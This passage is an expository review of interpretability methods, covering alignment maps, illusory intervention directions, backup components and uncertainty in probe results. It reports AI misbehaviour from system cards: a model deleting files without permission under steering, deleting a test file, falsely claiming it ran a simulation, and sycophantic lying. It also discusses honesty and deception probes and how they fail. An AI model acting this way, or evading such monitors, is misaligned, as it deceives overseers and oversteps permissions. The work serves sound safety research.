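The second condition allows the map to work like a lookup table. Because each activation vector belongs to exactly one input, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables from it and store them in the new coordinates. After a swap, these coordinates may describe a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map then only has to return an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network may compute its output in a completely different way.

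The first four conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet the second at initialisation, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has many more tokens than dimensions, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem leaves open whether training can find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name that hasn't been repeated. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. They used invertible neural networks with up to eight layers as alignment maps.

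These maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Random models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the map learned to do the task. As with probes on random networks, the activations still contain the names, and a powerful map can compute their order and find activations that lead to the right answer.

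On a second task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether either both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two candidate algorithms, which seemed to show where the network held their variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect for both algorithms in every layer, so it no longer suggested a location. IIA for a third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to maps that were still too small. Training may therefore fail to find a perfect map even if one exists.

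Simpler maps did work better as training progressed. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps, eight-layer maps were nearly perfect from the start. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. So a high IIA with a simple map seems to reflect something the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

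### The choice between linear and non-linear maps

A perfect IIA is uninformative if researchers allow any map. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly, and evidence is growing that networks encode some concepts in other ways. A low IIA could then mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple. The same problem arose in the debate over how powerful a probe should be, which, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it.

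Testing on new inputs partly addresses this problem, because a lookup table should fail on inputs it wasn't built for. The maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names, so testing on new names is a sensible minimum. Even a good result on new names wouldn't prove that the network uses the algorithm, since a map could learn a general rule that the network doesn't follow.

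### Directions that use a dormant pathway

Even linear maps can be misleading. The standard way to find them, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to train a direction or larger subspace so that swapping the activations along it changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can work through a part of the network that doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs.

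Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The first activation is disconnected, meaning it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and we swap in activations from a run with input 5.

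| Part swapped | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The swap therefore sets h2 to 2, a value it never has on real inputs, and the output becomes 5, just as if we had swapped h3.

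Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained two directions that should make the model predict the wrong name by swapping the information about which name came first. One was in an MLP layer, which processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total that passes information from layer to layer. The table gives the average percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between logits. A value of 100% means the preference disappeared, and a negative value means it grew.

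| Part swapped | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations, but the matrix applied to them has only 768 outputs, so it maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero on every input. Unlike in the steering experiments, the null space can be determined exactly from the weights. The disconnected part of the learned direction had no effect by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. We would expect this if the disconnected part supplied the variation between inputs and a nearly dormant part affected the output.

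When the researchers did the same to the direction in the residual stream, it kept most of its effect. They also found independent evidence for that location by computing a direction from the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention scores, without training on the outputs. This direction had an effect of 111.5%.

### Is the pathway really dormant?

Makelov and colleagues point out that in the three-unit network, which direction counts as real and which as illusory depends on the choice of axes. With the perpendicular axes (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1), the first axis carries the signal, the second doesn't affect the output and the third is always zero on real inputs. The illusory direction is then h3, because it combines the disconnected second axis with the dormant third. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components,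 such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in their 2024 reply and argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

A calculation shows why this kind of disagreement is hard to settle. Let c be the difference between the activations on two inputs and g the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 moves the activations by (d·c)d, so to first order the output changes by (d·c)(d·g). Suppose c = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). Along the original axes, the first activation is disconnected and the second is dormant, so swapping either one has no effect. Along axes at 45 and 135 degrees, swapping changes the output by 0.5 and −0.5. So we could equally say that the layer contains two directions that both carry the variable and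 cancel each other.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this second description but find it implausible, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Their doubt is reasonable, since the algebra produces a cancelling pair wherever a disconnected direction varies with the input and a dormant one could affect the output, so finding one is weak evidence of what the network learned. But swaps between these inputs can't rule the description out. It would help to find ordinary inputs on which the supposedly dormant direction varies, because they would show whether the model ever uses it.

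### When a part has more effect than the whole

Both learned directions in GPT-2 changed the output more than swapping the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common and explain why. To first order, the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping everything. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. If c = (1, 0) as before but g = (1, 1), the effects are:

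| Direction swapped | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Both dimensions | 1 |
| 0 degrees, along c | 1 |
| 22.5 degrees | 1.207 |
| 45 degrees, along g | 1 |
| 112.5 degrees | −0.207 |

An objective that rewards larger effects is highest at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the direction in which the activations change and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. But the direction at this angle doesn't isolate the variable any better than c does.

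They tested this on 14 language models. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Directions trained with DAS's usual objective had median effects of 1.6 to 3.0 times that, depending on the model. When they trained directions from the same starting points to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical error was 3%. The size of a learned effect therefore depends heavily on the objective.

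In earlier layers of six smaller models, swapping only the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When a small Qwen model judged a film review, for example, swapping the whole activation at a verb moved its answer 9% as far as replacing the review did, but swapping only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. Much of the extra effect of DAS swaps came from changes in attention. Holding the later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total extra effect, while whole-activation swaps kept 90% of their total effect.

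Testing on new inputs doesn't necessarily reveal this problem. On held-out sentence templates for the two-name version of the name task, DAS still had a larger effect than replacing the input in all 13 cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names, presumably because they had memorised the old ones, but a direction that pushes every input the same way can keep working on new names and templates.

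Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same location. This comparison takes little compute and would have flagged the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer. But it only checks the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. The illusory direction in the three-unit network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation. The direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole swap, even though Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence for that direction. In the table above, the directions at 0 and 45 degrees both match the effect of the whole swap, so training a direction to match that effect wouldn't distinguish between them.

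### Removing a component that has a backup

Dormant parts can also make a component look less important than it is, because they take over its function when researchers remove it. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

Backups are harder to detect than permanent duplicates. In the earlier network, A and B both copied the input X, and either was enough to make the output 1. A second network is the same except that B = ReLU(X − A), so B becomes active only when A is below X.

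| Experiment | Output with a duplicate | Output with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove A | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove B | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove both | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, remove A but hold B at its usual value | 1 | 0 |

Only the last experiment distinguishes the networks. In the second network, only A contributes to the output on ordinary inputs, but removing A doesn't change the output, because B switches on. Just recording B would also have distinguished the networks, since on ordinary inputs with X = 1, B is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

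Researchers who want to delete a harmful behaviour need to know whether the network can still produce it without A, which they can test by removing A and letting B respond. Those who want to know how the network produces the behaviour need to hold B fixed when they remove A, because this measures what A contributes in normal operation.

Language models have far more combinations to test. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If removing one head has no effect, the head may contribute nothing to the task, or it may normally do all of the work, with other heads taking over when it is removed.

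### Which explanations an intervention rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the effect of a change to a network is identifiable, because the network and the change are both fully specified. But the claim that the mechanism is located in the changed component isn't identifiable in the same way. An intervention rules out only the explanations that predict a result other than the one observed.

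If adding a vector makes a model's text more formal, the later layers must respond to that vector, but a huge number of other vectors would raise the formality score just as much. If swapping the whole activation at one location changes the answer, that location carries relevant information on those inputs, but the swap doesn't show which direction carries it. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rules out every algorithm that, under the same map, predicts a different output on any of the tested swaps. In the tiny XOR network, 159 mappings remained.

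More swaps can reduce that number if the researcher has limited the maps in advance. Without such limits, the theorem implies that every algorithm that solves the task has a perfect map, so more swaps don't help. The researcher therefore has to choose a restriction, and swaps alone can't show which one is right.

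## How uncertainty in inferred values is reported

Interpretability papers often report a fitted quantity as a single number, without a range. For example, researchers estimate IIA from a limited sample of swaps and often find the alignment map through a search that involves chance, but according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they typically report IIA as one figure. An error bar helps only if readers know what the researchers varied to get it.

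### Five sources of uncertainty

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "harmful" and reports its accuracy and its largest weight. These numbers are uncertain for several reasons:

- The test data are finite, so other test prompts would give a slightly different accuracy.
- The training data are finite, so other training prompts would give a different probe.
- Many fitting methods start from random values, so a new seed can change the result.
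- The researcher chose a layer, a penalty and a way of scaling the activations, and could reasonably have chosen others.
- Even with all of these fixed, other weights may explain the same data equally well.

The probe on two always-equal activations shows that the error bar for one of these sources can be tiny while the error bar for another is huge. With unlimited data, the probe makes no errors, so the error bar on its accuracy has zero length. With a slight penalty on squared weights, every training sample and every seed gives the weights (1, 1), so those error bars have zero length too. But if the researcher halves h2 before fitting, perhaps during routine rescaling, its weight must be twice as large to have the same effect, which makes the penalty on it four times as large. The weights then become (1.6, 0.4) in the original units, and the fit is still perfect. Without any penalty, any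 value of w1 can give a perfect fit.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity to analysis choices as the largest result minus the smallest, divided by the average. Across the two scalings, this gives 0 for accuracy and 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, for w1. The measure depends on which settings the researcher tries, so a more extreme rescaling would increase the value for w1.

### The error bars on the Gemini probes

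Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain their error bars in unusual detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models prompted to do the same. Each classifier's score was a weighted average of its error rates on nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks.

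The researchers trained 100 copies of each type of probe with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set, a separate set of prompts used to choose between them. They considered seed choice the main source of uncertainty, because another 100 seeds might have led them to select a probe with a different test error. They ran each language model only once, with random sampling switched off, so there was no variation between seeds. For these models, they counted the uncertainty from using a finite test set. An error rate p measured on n prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and they combined these variances across test sets to get a 95% interval.

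The usual way to get an interval for the probes would be a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 100 seeds at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and selects the best seed in each draw. This works badly because the same few seeds are selected in most draws. The best seed appears in a draw with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and is selected whenever it appears. One of the best three seeds is selected in 95% of draws, so the interval would depend almost entirely on three probes.

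Kramár and colleagues therefore smoothed the results first:

1. They discarded failed runs and treated each remaining seed as a point, with its validation error on one axis and its test error, converted to log-odds, on the other.
2. They replaced each point with a bell-shaped cloud, so that the clouds together formed a smooth distribution.
3. They drew as many synthetic seeds from this distribution as there were real ones, selected the one with the lowest validation error and recorded its test error.
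4. They repeated the third step 20,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the recorded errors.

For 100 points in two dimensions, the standard rule for cloud width makes each cloud about 46% as wide as the spread of all the points, so a synthetic seed can have a lower validation error than any of the trained probes.

The paper shows both kinds of interval in the same chart, although they measure different things. The probe intervals show how much the test error would vary with another 100 seeds, and the language-model intervals show how precisely the test set measures the error rate. Readers therefore can't compare the bar lengths directly, though Kramár and colleagues state the difference clearly.

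The probe intervals leave out test-set noise, which can be large. One test set contains harmless conversations about security that resemble attacks. All the error rates reported for it are multiples of 1/61, which suggests it has 61 conversations. The selected probe wrongly flagged 11.48% of them, or 7. By the formula used for the language models, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 19%. This test set has little weight in the overall score, but the uncertainty matters to readers interested in such conversations.

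Neither kind of interval accounts for the choice of weights in the score. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the selected classifiers missed too many attacks. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error of all the classifiers, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe's error was 0.88%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth at 1.32%. The paper discloses the change and gives both sets of results, which is more informative than a wider interval would be.

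They also built a combined system that sends the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe is unsure to a language model. To compute the system's margin of error, they multiplied the probe's margin by 0.92 and the language model's by 0.08, then took the square root of the sum of their squares. If both margins were 0.5 percentage points, the combined margin would be 0.46, almost all of it from variation across the probe's seeds. The combined margin therefore includes test-set noise only for the 8% of prompts that the language model judges, although the other 92% also come from a finite test set.

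All these intervals concern error rates. They don't show whether the 100 probes relied on similar directions in the activations or whether any of those directions is the one Gemini uses. A short error bar in this chart is therefore not evidence that a probe found Gemini's representation of cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues don't claim that it is.

### Readouts in two system cards

AI companies also publish probe readouts in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts. Anthropic had earlier made such probes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a list of 171 emotion words. The model wrote stories in which characters felt each emotion, and the researchers extracted the pattern of activations characteristic of that emotion.

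Anthropic applied its probes to 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. Rewording 90 of them positively lowered the average sadness readout from 0.014 to 0.007. The text gives no interval for either number, although it mentions overlapping confidence intervals when comparing topics. The researchers also had a language model rate the emotions expressed in the answers. The correlations between these ratings and the readouts ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 and are also reported without intervals. If the 450 answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.09 to 0.27 for the weakest correlation and 0.38 to 0.53 for the strongest. These intervals would account only for the sampling of questions, and a new set of stories could also give different probes.

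The card gives intervals for its steering experiments. In one experiment, adding vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, like deleting files without permission. The error bars are 95% intervals across scenarios in that experiment, and across repeated samples of the model's response in another. These intervals measure how reliably a particular vector has its effect, but not how much the vector would change if the researchers fitted it again, or how many other vectors would have the same effect.

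No interval in the card captures the uncertainty that shows when two methods disagree. To check whether the model recognised tests as tests, Anthropic used a probe and an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words. Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with judgements based on the verbaliser, but doesn't give the correlation. Using the verbaliser's descriptions together with the model's own text, it found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. The share could therefore range from 7.6% to 17.0%, depending only on how one counts the ambiguous turns.

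In another case, the model deleted a test file, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens. An SAE had no active features for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. That is possible, but Barez and colleagues warn that verbalisers can reconstruct the model's input and infer a plausible description from it. The instructions here mentioned a reward for making tests pass, so a verbaliser could have mentioned grading based on the instructions alone.

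Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on similar verbal readouts. A Claude-based investigator searched transcripts for readouts that differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. In one example, the model claimed to have run a simulation, while the readout was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment." The transcript confirms that the model could not run code, but only the readout indicates that the model internally represented its claim as false.

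Each behaviour received a rating on a five-point scale for how informative the readouts were about the model's motives. Anthropic gives no interval for the ratings and no measure of how often the readouts are wrong. It also can't estimate how common the behaviours are from these transcripts, because it chose transcripts that had already raised concerns. In the same document, scores from Anthropic's behavioural tests have 95% intervals based on about 4,100 investigations per model.

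Verbal readouts have no standard error, but researchers could measure their reliability by training several verbalisers with different seeds and counting how many give the same description. Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring how much people agree when they interpret the same explanation, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

### Fixing one value and refitting the rest

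The profile likelihood, described in the first section, can show whether the data determine a numerical value such as a probe weight. The weight is fixed at a series of values, the other weights are refitted each time, and the resulting error is plotted against the fixed value. The curve forms a valley if the data determine the weight, and is flat if the other weights can fully compensate for changes in it.

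The table applies this to the two activations that are always equal and to the nearly equal pair, which had 100 samples and true weights of (2, 0). The figures for the nearly equal pair are calculated for a typical sample, assuming the best unpenalised fit matches the true weights exactly. The last column adds the earlier penalty, 5 times the sum of squared weights, to the squared error.

| w1 fixed at | Always equal: refitted w2 | Always equal: error | Nearly equal: rise in error | Nearly equal: rise in error plus penalty |
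|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.96 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.99 | 40.0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 3.96 | 92.0 |

A 95% interval ends where the profile curve has risen 3.84 above its minimum. In the nearly equal case, the interval for w1 runs from 0.03 to 3.97 without the penalty. Including the penalty would narrow it to 0.46 to 1.66, which excludes the true value of 2. Researchers who fit with a penalty therefore need to profile the error alone, since otherwise the curve partly measures their preference for small weights.

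Adding data shows whether a wide valley is due to a small sample. Doubling the sample would narrow the interval in the nearly equal case from ±1.97 to ±1.39, but the curve for always-equal activations would stay flat.

For a linear probe fitted by least squares, the researcher can calculate the whole curve from one matrix without refitting. For an SAE, the researcher would have to retrain the model for every point, and training may stop at a poor solution. The recorded error is then too high, which makes the curve look steeper and the value look more certain than it is. Running each refit from several seeds and keeping the lowest error reduces this problem.

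### Reporting a set of explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report the whole equivalence class. In practice, they would report a confidence set, which contains every explanation that a statistical test doesn't reject at a chosen significance level.

In the nearly equal example, the 95% set of weight pairs is a thin ellipse about 6.9 units long and 0.35 wide. Separate intervals for the two weights, about 0 to 4 for w1 and −2 to 2 for w2, would not show this shape. A reader might think w1 = 4 and w2 = 2 are possible together, but their sum would be 6, and the data constrain the sum to within about 0.2 of 2.

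The paper also suggests a Bayesian approach, in which the researcher gives each explanation a prior probability and uses the data to update it to a posterior probability. In the earlier network, where units A and B both copy the input, three circuits passed the removal test (A alone, B alone, and both). If each has a prior probability of 1/3, setting A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out B alone and leaves the other two with 1/2 each. Setting B to 1 then rules out A alone, so the circuit with both units has a probability of 1. The paper proposes choosing interventions by how much they are expected to reduce the uncertainty.

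That probability of 1 applies only among the three listed candidates. The earlier network in which B is only a backup would give the same results in both experiments, but a researcher who hadn't listed it as a separate candidate could not assign it any posterior probability.

The prior can also make an undetermined number look precise. In the always-equal case, suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. The data fix the sum of the weights at 2 but don't change the uncertainty in their difference. The posterior for w1 is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of τ/√2. With τ = 10, the 95% interval is 1 ± 13.9, and with τ = 0.1 it is 1 ± 0.14. The paper is right that a posterior can stay spread out over an equivalence class, but only if the prior is spread out over it too. Reporting the prior interval next to the posterior one would show how much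 the data contributed.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, apply Bayesian methods to explanations such as "wings matter for recognising planes". They point out that researchers can't confidently estimate how important a concept is if the concept is missing from the images they study, or if the network's activations barely encode it.

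Their method starts from a separate model that can compare images with text. Let θ be the angle between that model's vectors for an image and for the word "wing", and let α measure how poorly the network's activations reproduce the model's scores for "wing" across all images. The readout for the image is then

cos θ · cos α ± sin θ · sin α.

The interval is 0.49 ± 0.15 for θ = 60° and α = 10°. With the same θ but α = 60°, meaning that the activations reproduce the scores badly, it is 0.25 ± 0.75. Piratla and colleagues also estimated uncertainty from the spread of the readouts after refitting the concept vectors many times, but found this to be a poor measure.

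They then fit weights that predict the network's output from the readouts, and obtain a posterior for each weight. The prior is a bell curve around zero whose width is inversely proportional to the concept's average error, so an error of 0.75 gives a prior one fifth as wide as an error of 0.15. This stops noisy concepts from looking important by chance. They prove that in an ordinary linear fit, this risk grows with the number of irrelevant concepts. But a weight near zero with a narrow interval could mean either that the concept doesn't matter or that the method couldn't measure it, so readers need to see the readout errors as well as the intervals.

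### A model report for one probe

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what they are trying to explain, how much error remains, whether the evidence supports one explanation or a class of them, how uncertain the estimates are, how the result compares with a null control, and how far the claim extends. Researchers don't need to use the paper's formal notation to do this.

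Such a report might look like this for a linear probe for "harmful", using invented numbers. The probe reads one layer of a language model, in which activations 17 and 42 are nearly equal on ordinary prompts. It predicts the label that human raters gave each prompt, and it gets 6.0% of 4,000 test prompts wrong.

| Source of uncertainty | Accuracy | Weight on activation 17 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the fitted value) | 94.0% | 1.0 |
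| Finite test data | 93.3% to 94.7% | Does not apply |
| Finite training data, 200 refits on resampled prompts | 93.6% to 94.3% | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Random seed, 10 refits | No change | No change |
| Analysis choices, 12 combinations of penalty and scaling | 92.8% to 94.4% | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Fits that the training data don't exclude, from the profile | 93.9% to 94.1% | −1.9 to 4.1 |

The accuracy is well determined. The profile shows that the weight could be negative, although the refits alone would suggest that it is well determined too. The sum of the weights on activations 17 and 42 is between 1.9 and 2.1.

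For one test prompt, both activations equal 1 and the rest of the probe adds 0.1, so the readout is 2.1, with a range of 2.0 to 2.2. Setting activation 42 to zero changes the readout to 1.1, with a range of −1.8 to 4.2.

None of 99 randomly initialised networks reached 94.0% accuracy, so the p-value is 0.01. The report would conclude that the label is decodable on prompts like those tested and that training made it easier to decode. It would make no claim about which of the two activations carries the information or whether later layers use it.

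### Cost and exploratory work

One objection to such reports is that they take too much work. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation scheme, which also covers stability across seeds and settings, could require too many resources for large studies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that many checks require no retraining of the network. Researchers can store the activations once and reuse them for every bootstrap sample, and some null controls need at most one run of the network.

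This reply is convincing for most probes. Kramár and colleagues stored activations on disk, which let them train with 100 seeds. The reply is weaker for probes trained on very long prompts, which took 22 times the resources of training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in memory. It is weaker still for SAEs, since each new seed requires another full training run. The checks that need the least compute also tend to measure test-set noise or compare the result with a null control. Finding the range of equally good fits usually takes more work, except for simple linear probes.

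Another objection is that researchers need freedom to explore before they know what to measure. For that reason, the paper exempts work that generates hypotheses without testing them. This is sensible, but it can be hard to say where exploration ends. Anthropic's search through flagged transcripts used exploratory methods, yet the company used it to check the reliability of its safety assessment and concluded that none of the behaviours indicated a significant misalignment concern. That conclusion requires an estimate of how often the readouts miss something present or report something absent. Researchers could estimate this by running the same verbaliser on new transcripts from models in which they had planted a known hidden motive.

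## When a good fit justifies reading a value directly

The example report on the "harmful" probe claimed only that the label is decodable. Researchers often want to claim more, such as that the probe reads the model's own judgement of whether a request is harmful. Whether they can justify that claim depends on the kind of experiment they ran and what they mean by "the value".

### What each kind of evidence supports

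Joshi and colleagues take their three levels of causal evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies them to refusal.

| Level | What the researcher does | What the result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Records activations at one layer and finds that they predict refusals | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
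| Intervention | Overwrites those activations and measures how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes the refusal rate on prompts like those tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Takes one prompt that got past the safeguards and asks which change would have led to a refusal | This change would have led to a refusal on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

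An association between two things can mislead because a third may cause both. Suppose an early layer detects words about weapons and passes this information along two separate routes, one to the layer a researcher probes and one to the components that make the model refuse. The probe will predict refusals well, even though nothing in the probed layer affects them.

An intervention can rule this out, but researchers usually report its effect as an average. If overwriting a layer raises the number of refusals from 40 to 70 out of 100 prompts, the model may have started refusing 30 prompts and changed nothing else, or it may have started refusing all 60 that it used to answer and started answering 30 that it used to refuse. Saying what would have happened on a particular prompt requires a counterfactual claim.

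Counterfactual claims about raw activations seem easier to verify than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. But a network together with its input distribution is already a causal model, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers, overwrite one layer's activations and see whether the model refuses.

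A claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", is harder to test. The researcher has to know which activations would have been different, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. The researcher also has to decide whether to let backup components respond to the change.

Stronger evidence doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Many different vectors might have turned the same reply into a refusal.

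### One honesty probe, three readings

A probe for honesty might give a reply a score of 0.9. Someone could interpret this score in three ways, each of which needs different evidence: as a prediction of the label, as a number that all good fits agree on, or as the value of a variable that the network uses.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on linear honesty probes that cover all three. Most used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), on earlier tests in which models lie to reach a goal, and on two new datasets of lies.

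### Reading the score as a prediction of the label

To read a value directly, people only need a probe that predicts well on inputs like the ones they will use it on, even if its weights aren't unique.

Within each dataset, the probes met this condition, scoring above 0.95 at ranking honest examples above dishonest ones. Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement also worked well on the other four. But on the two new datasets of lies, the probes scored only about 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

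One of these datasets covers sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with an added user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. This assumes the model still internally favoured its first answer. If the user's opinion had changed that preference too, the reply was honest, and a probe that scored it as honest would be correct despite disagreeing with the label.

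A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so the labels were predictable from the activations. The narrower probes had learned something that didn't extend to the new lies. Ying and colleagues warn that other types of deception could evade even a broadly trained probe.

### Reading the score as a quantity that good fits share

This reading requires that every probe that fits about equally well gives about the same score on the input in question. Ying and colleagues provide a partial test of this. They measured the similarity of two probes with weights wA and wB as

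wAᵀΣwB / √(wAᵀΣwA · wBᵀΣwB),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' readouts on those data. In the earlier example with two nearly equal activations, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0, but their similarity on this measure is 0.995.

The measure predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Part of this success is unsurprising, because a probe trained on the test dataset ranks its examples almost perfectly, so its readout can stand in for the label. Correlating another probe's readout with it is therefore close to measuring the other probe's accuracy. Still, the cosine's much lower R² shows that the angle between two probes' weights can tell us little about whether the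 probes agree.

The directions were not unique, so it would be a mistake to call any one of them *the* honesty direction. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each predicted the labels well in every dataset. The first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading.

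Probes with highly correlated readouts can still disagree on the particular input someone wants to read, as in the example of the two nearly equal activations. The comparison also has to include probes that fit well but that the usual training method wouldn't produce.

### Reading the score as a variable the network uses

This is the reading that most people want from an honesty probe, and it needs much more support:

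- independent evidence of how the network encodes the variable, for example along a single direction;
- a proof or a thorough search showing that this encoding is unique, apart from changes that are harmless for the purpose;
- accurate readouts on new kinds of input;
- interventions whose results contradict specific rival explanations.

The evidence on encoding is mixed. Ying and colleagues, who looked only for linear structure, removed the directions that several datasets shared. Each dataset still had directions that predicted its own labels but were close to chance on the others. The network may therefore use several narrower variables and none for honesty in general. Joshi and colleagues describe a related possibility, that a concept takes up several dimensions and probes trained on different data each find a different part of it. One way to test a proposed encoding would be to predict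 the activations from the variable, as Kutluozen and colleagues did with vision models.

The five perpendicular directions are evidence against uniqueness, but how much this matters depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher who wants to steer a model may need to identify only the subspace that belongs to a concept. Someone who only monitors a model's replies could use any of the five directions.

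The narrower probes failed on new kinds of input, with scores of 0.55. Training the model further can also make a probe less reliable. Probes trained on four of the five types of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the version trained to be a chatbot. Even success on new inputs wouldn't be enough to justify reading a value directly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical transformations of them and on question answering, but cautions that such probes may not measure "truth".

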